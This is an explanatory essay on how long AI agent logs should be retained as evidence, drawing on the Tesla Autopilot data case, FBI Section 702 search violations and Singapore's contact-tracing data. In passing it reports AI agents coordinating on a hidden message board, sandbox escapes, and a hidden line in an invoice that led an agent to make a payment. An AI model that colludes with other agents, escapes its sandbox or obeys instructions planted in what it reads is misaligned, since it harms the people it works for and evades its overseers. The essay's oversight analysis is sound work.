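Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent but had not hidden or destroyed evidence on purpose, and ordered it to pay the costs of recovering the data. A member of Tesla's Autopilot team had testified that somebody probably deleted the copy in the central database. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla has appealed, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting it in July. Tesla argued that the data showed the driver had time to react, while the plaintiffs argued that it showed the car had failed to warn him.

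A company with sole control of a record can therefore deprive the other side of evidence just by searching badly. The plaintiffs were able to get a second copy and proof of the upload from the wrecked car, but the supplier in the invoice case has no similar source. But if the bank had required a signed log receipt for the payment, the firm couldn't plausibly deny that the session existed. The custodians should copy the encrypted log before anyone tries to open it.

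### When stored data gets a second use

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each person. The resulting database also includes messages that Americans send to those foreigners, and the FBI can search it. The rules for searching required each search to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

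In an April 2022 opinion, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court called the FBI's violations "persistent and widespread". Agents had made about 278,000 improper searches. They had searched for 133 people arrested around the time of protests in 2020, and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department lawyers decided that only eight of the donor search terms had sufficient ties to foreign influence.

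The rules alone didn't prevent these violations. The violations were discovered because the FBI's systems recorded searches, and Justice Department lawyers outside the FBI reviewed samples and reported problems to the court. But the lawyers reviewed the searches only afterwards, and the public didn't learn of the court's opinion until May 2023. The people affected couldn't complain because nobody had told them about the searches.

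Changes to the search system probably did more to prevent misuse. The FBI stopped including Section 702 data in searches by default, so agents had to opt in, and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Official counts of searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in 2021 to about 119,000 in 2022, although a single cyberattack investigation had inflated the 2021 figure.

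Singapore had a similar problem with its Covid contact-tracing system. The government had promised to use the data only for contact tracing, but in January 2021 a minister, answering a question from a member of parliament, disclosed that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations. They had already used it in a murder case, and no technical safeguard had prevented them. Parliament then limited police use to seven types of serious crime.

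A sealed log would have stopped an individual agent from typing in 19,000 names, because the custodians would have had to open it first. Publishing an entry for each opening would also reveal a mass search much sooner than an internal audit would. But a count of openings doesn't show whether each one was justified, so someone independent of the custodians and the police still needs to read a sample of the court orders and compare them with what the custodians released.

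### A 30-day loop against known delays

Suppose companies overwrote AI logs after 30 days, but somebody could stop the overwriting when an incident was discovered. The table shows which logs would have survived from the Hugging Face breach, the sandbox escapes that Anthropic found in July, and the invoice case.

| Event that freezes the loop | Date | Oldest record left | What has already gone |
|---|---|---|---|
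| OpenAI staff see the agents' message board | About 26 May | 26 April | The first file, from 20 April |
| A security tool raises an alert at OpenAI | 27 June | 28 May | The first message, from 12 May, and the two weeks after it |
| The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents | 19 July | 19 June | The first two months |
| Anthropic reviews its transcripts | July | June | The incidents from April |
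| The supplier complains | 20 April | 21 March | The whole 3 March session |

On 19 July the loop would still have held a record of the breach, but would have lost the early messages that help explain how the agents came to work together. It would have lost everything that mattered in the invoice case and in Anthropic's April incidents.

The longest of these delays is 90 days, from the first file to the alert of 19 July. Companies also take time to tell outsiders, and Google took nearly two months with its Gemini incidents. Adding 60 days for disclosure gives 150 days, so a six-month log would have covered all these cases with about a month to spare. This evidence is thin and probably understates the real delays. Anthropic could find incidents from April only because it still had the transcripts. If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, incidents that take longer to notice may never appear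 in the statistics.

### Narrower schemes compared

A short loop would be much more useful if certain events automatically locked a session's record, as an inflating airbag locks a car's. A filter for suspicious behaviour would probably have missed the invoice, but software can easily detect the first payment to a new bank account. With that trigger, the firm's system would have saved the session on 3 March, before anybody suspected a problem. Other triggers might be a change to someone's access rights or a bank's request to return a payment. The law would have to specify the triggers, since a firm that chose its own could leave out inconvenient ones.

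Another option is to keep logs for six months only if an agent can move money, use credentials or change important systems, which is similar to what Ezell and colleagues recommend for agents with financial powers. A firm could try to get around this rule by having one agent read the invoice and a second make the payment. The second agent's log would then show an instruction to pay but not the hidden line in the invoice that led to it. The duty to keep logs should therefore cover every agent whose output led to the payment.

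Users could also keep their own copies. This would suit personal chats, where the user is often the person harmed and already has the text. It would work badly in the invoice case, where the user is the payments firm. A copy is also useful only if it can be read. The hacker in the Tesla case says the company has since tightened its controls so much that he couldn't extract the data from a crash today.

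Finally, a provider could keep only fingerprints, which are useful only if somebody else has saved the text. For ordinary chats, it makes sense for the provider to keep the fingerprints and the user's device to keep the text, so that the user could prove that a conversation was genuine.

| Scheme | Evidence kept | People exposed | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every conversation for six months | Nearly everything | Almost everyone who uses AI | Hard on a hosted service, easy with a model run at home |
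| 30-day loop with automatic triggers | Everything for 30 days, then only frozen sessions | Everyone briefly, a few people for longer | Moderate, since people can design actions to avoid known triggers |
| Six months for agents with money, credentials or system access | Full sessions, including those nobody found suspicious | Staff, customers and suppliers who appear in them | Moderate, since a firm can hide an agent or split its work |
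| Copies held by users | Whatever the user saves | Mainly the user and people they mention | Very easy for a user at fault |
| Fingerprints only | No text | Almost nobody | Very easy, by deleting the text |

The six-month log for powerful agents provides the best evidence relative to the number of people it exposes. It is also easier to enforce than a logging rule for chats, because a bank's records show which payments should have a log. For agents with fewer powers, a looped log that automatic triggers can freeze is a reasonable fallback, provided that anyone who has been harmed can also ask for a freeze.
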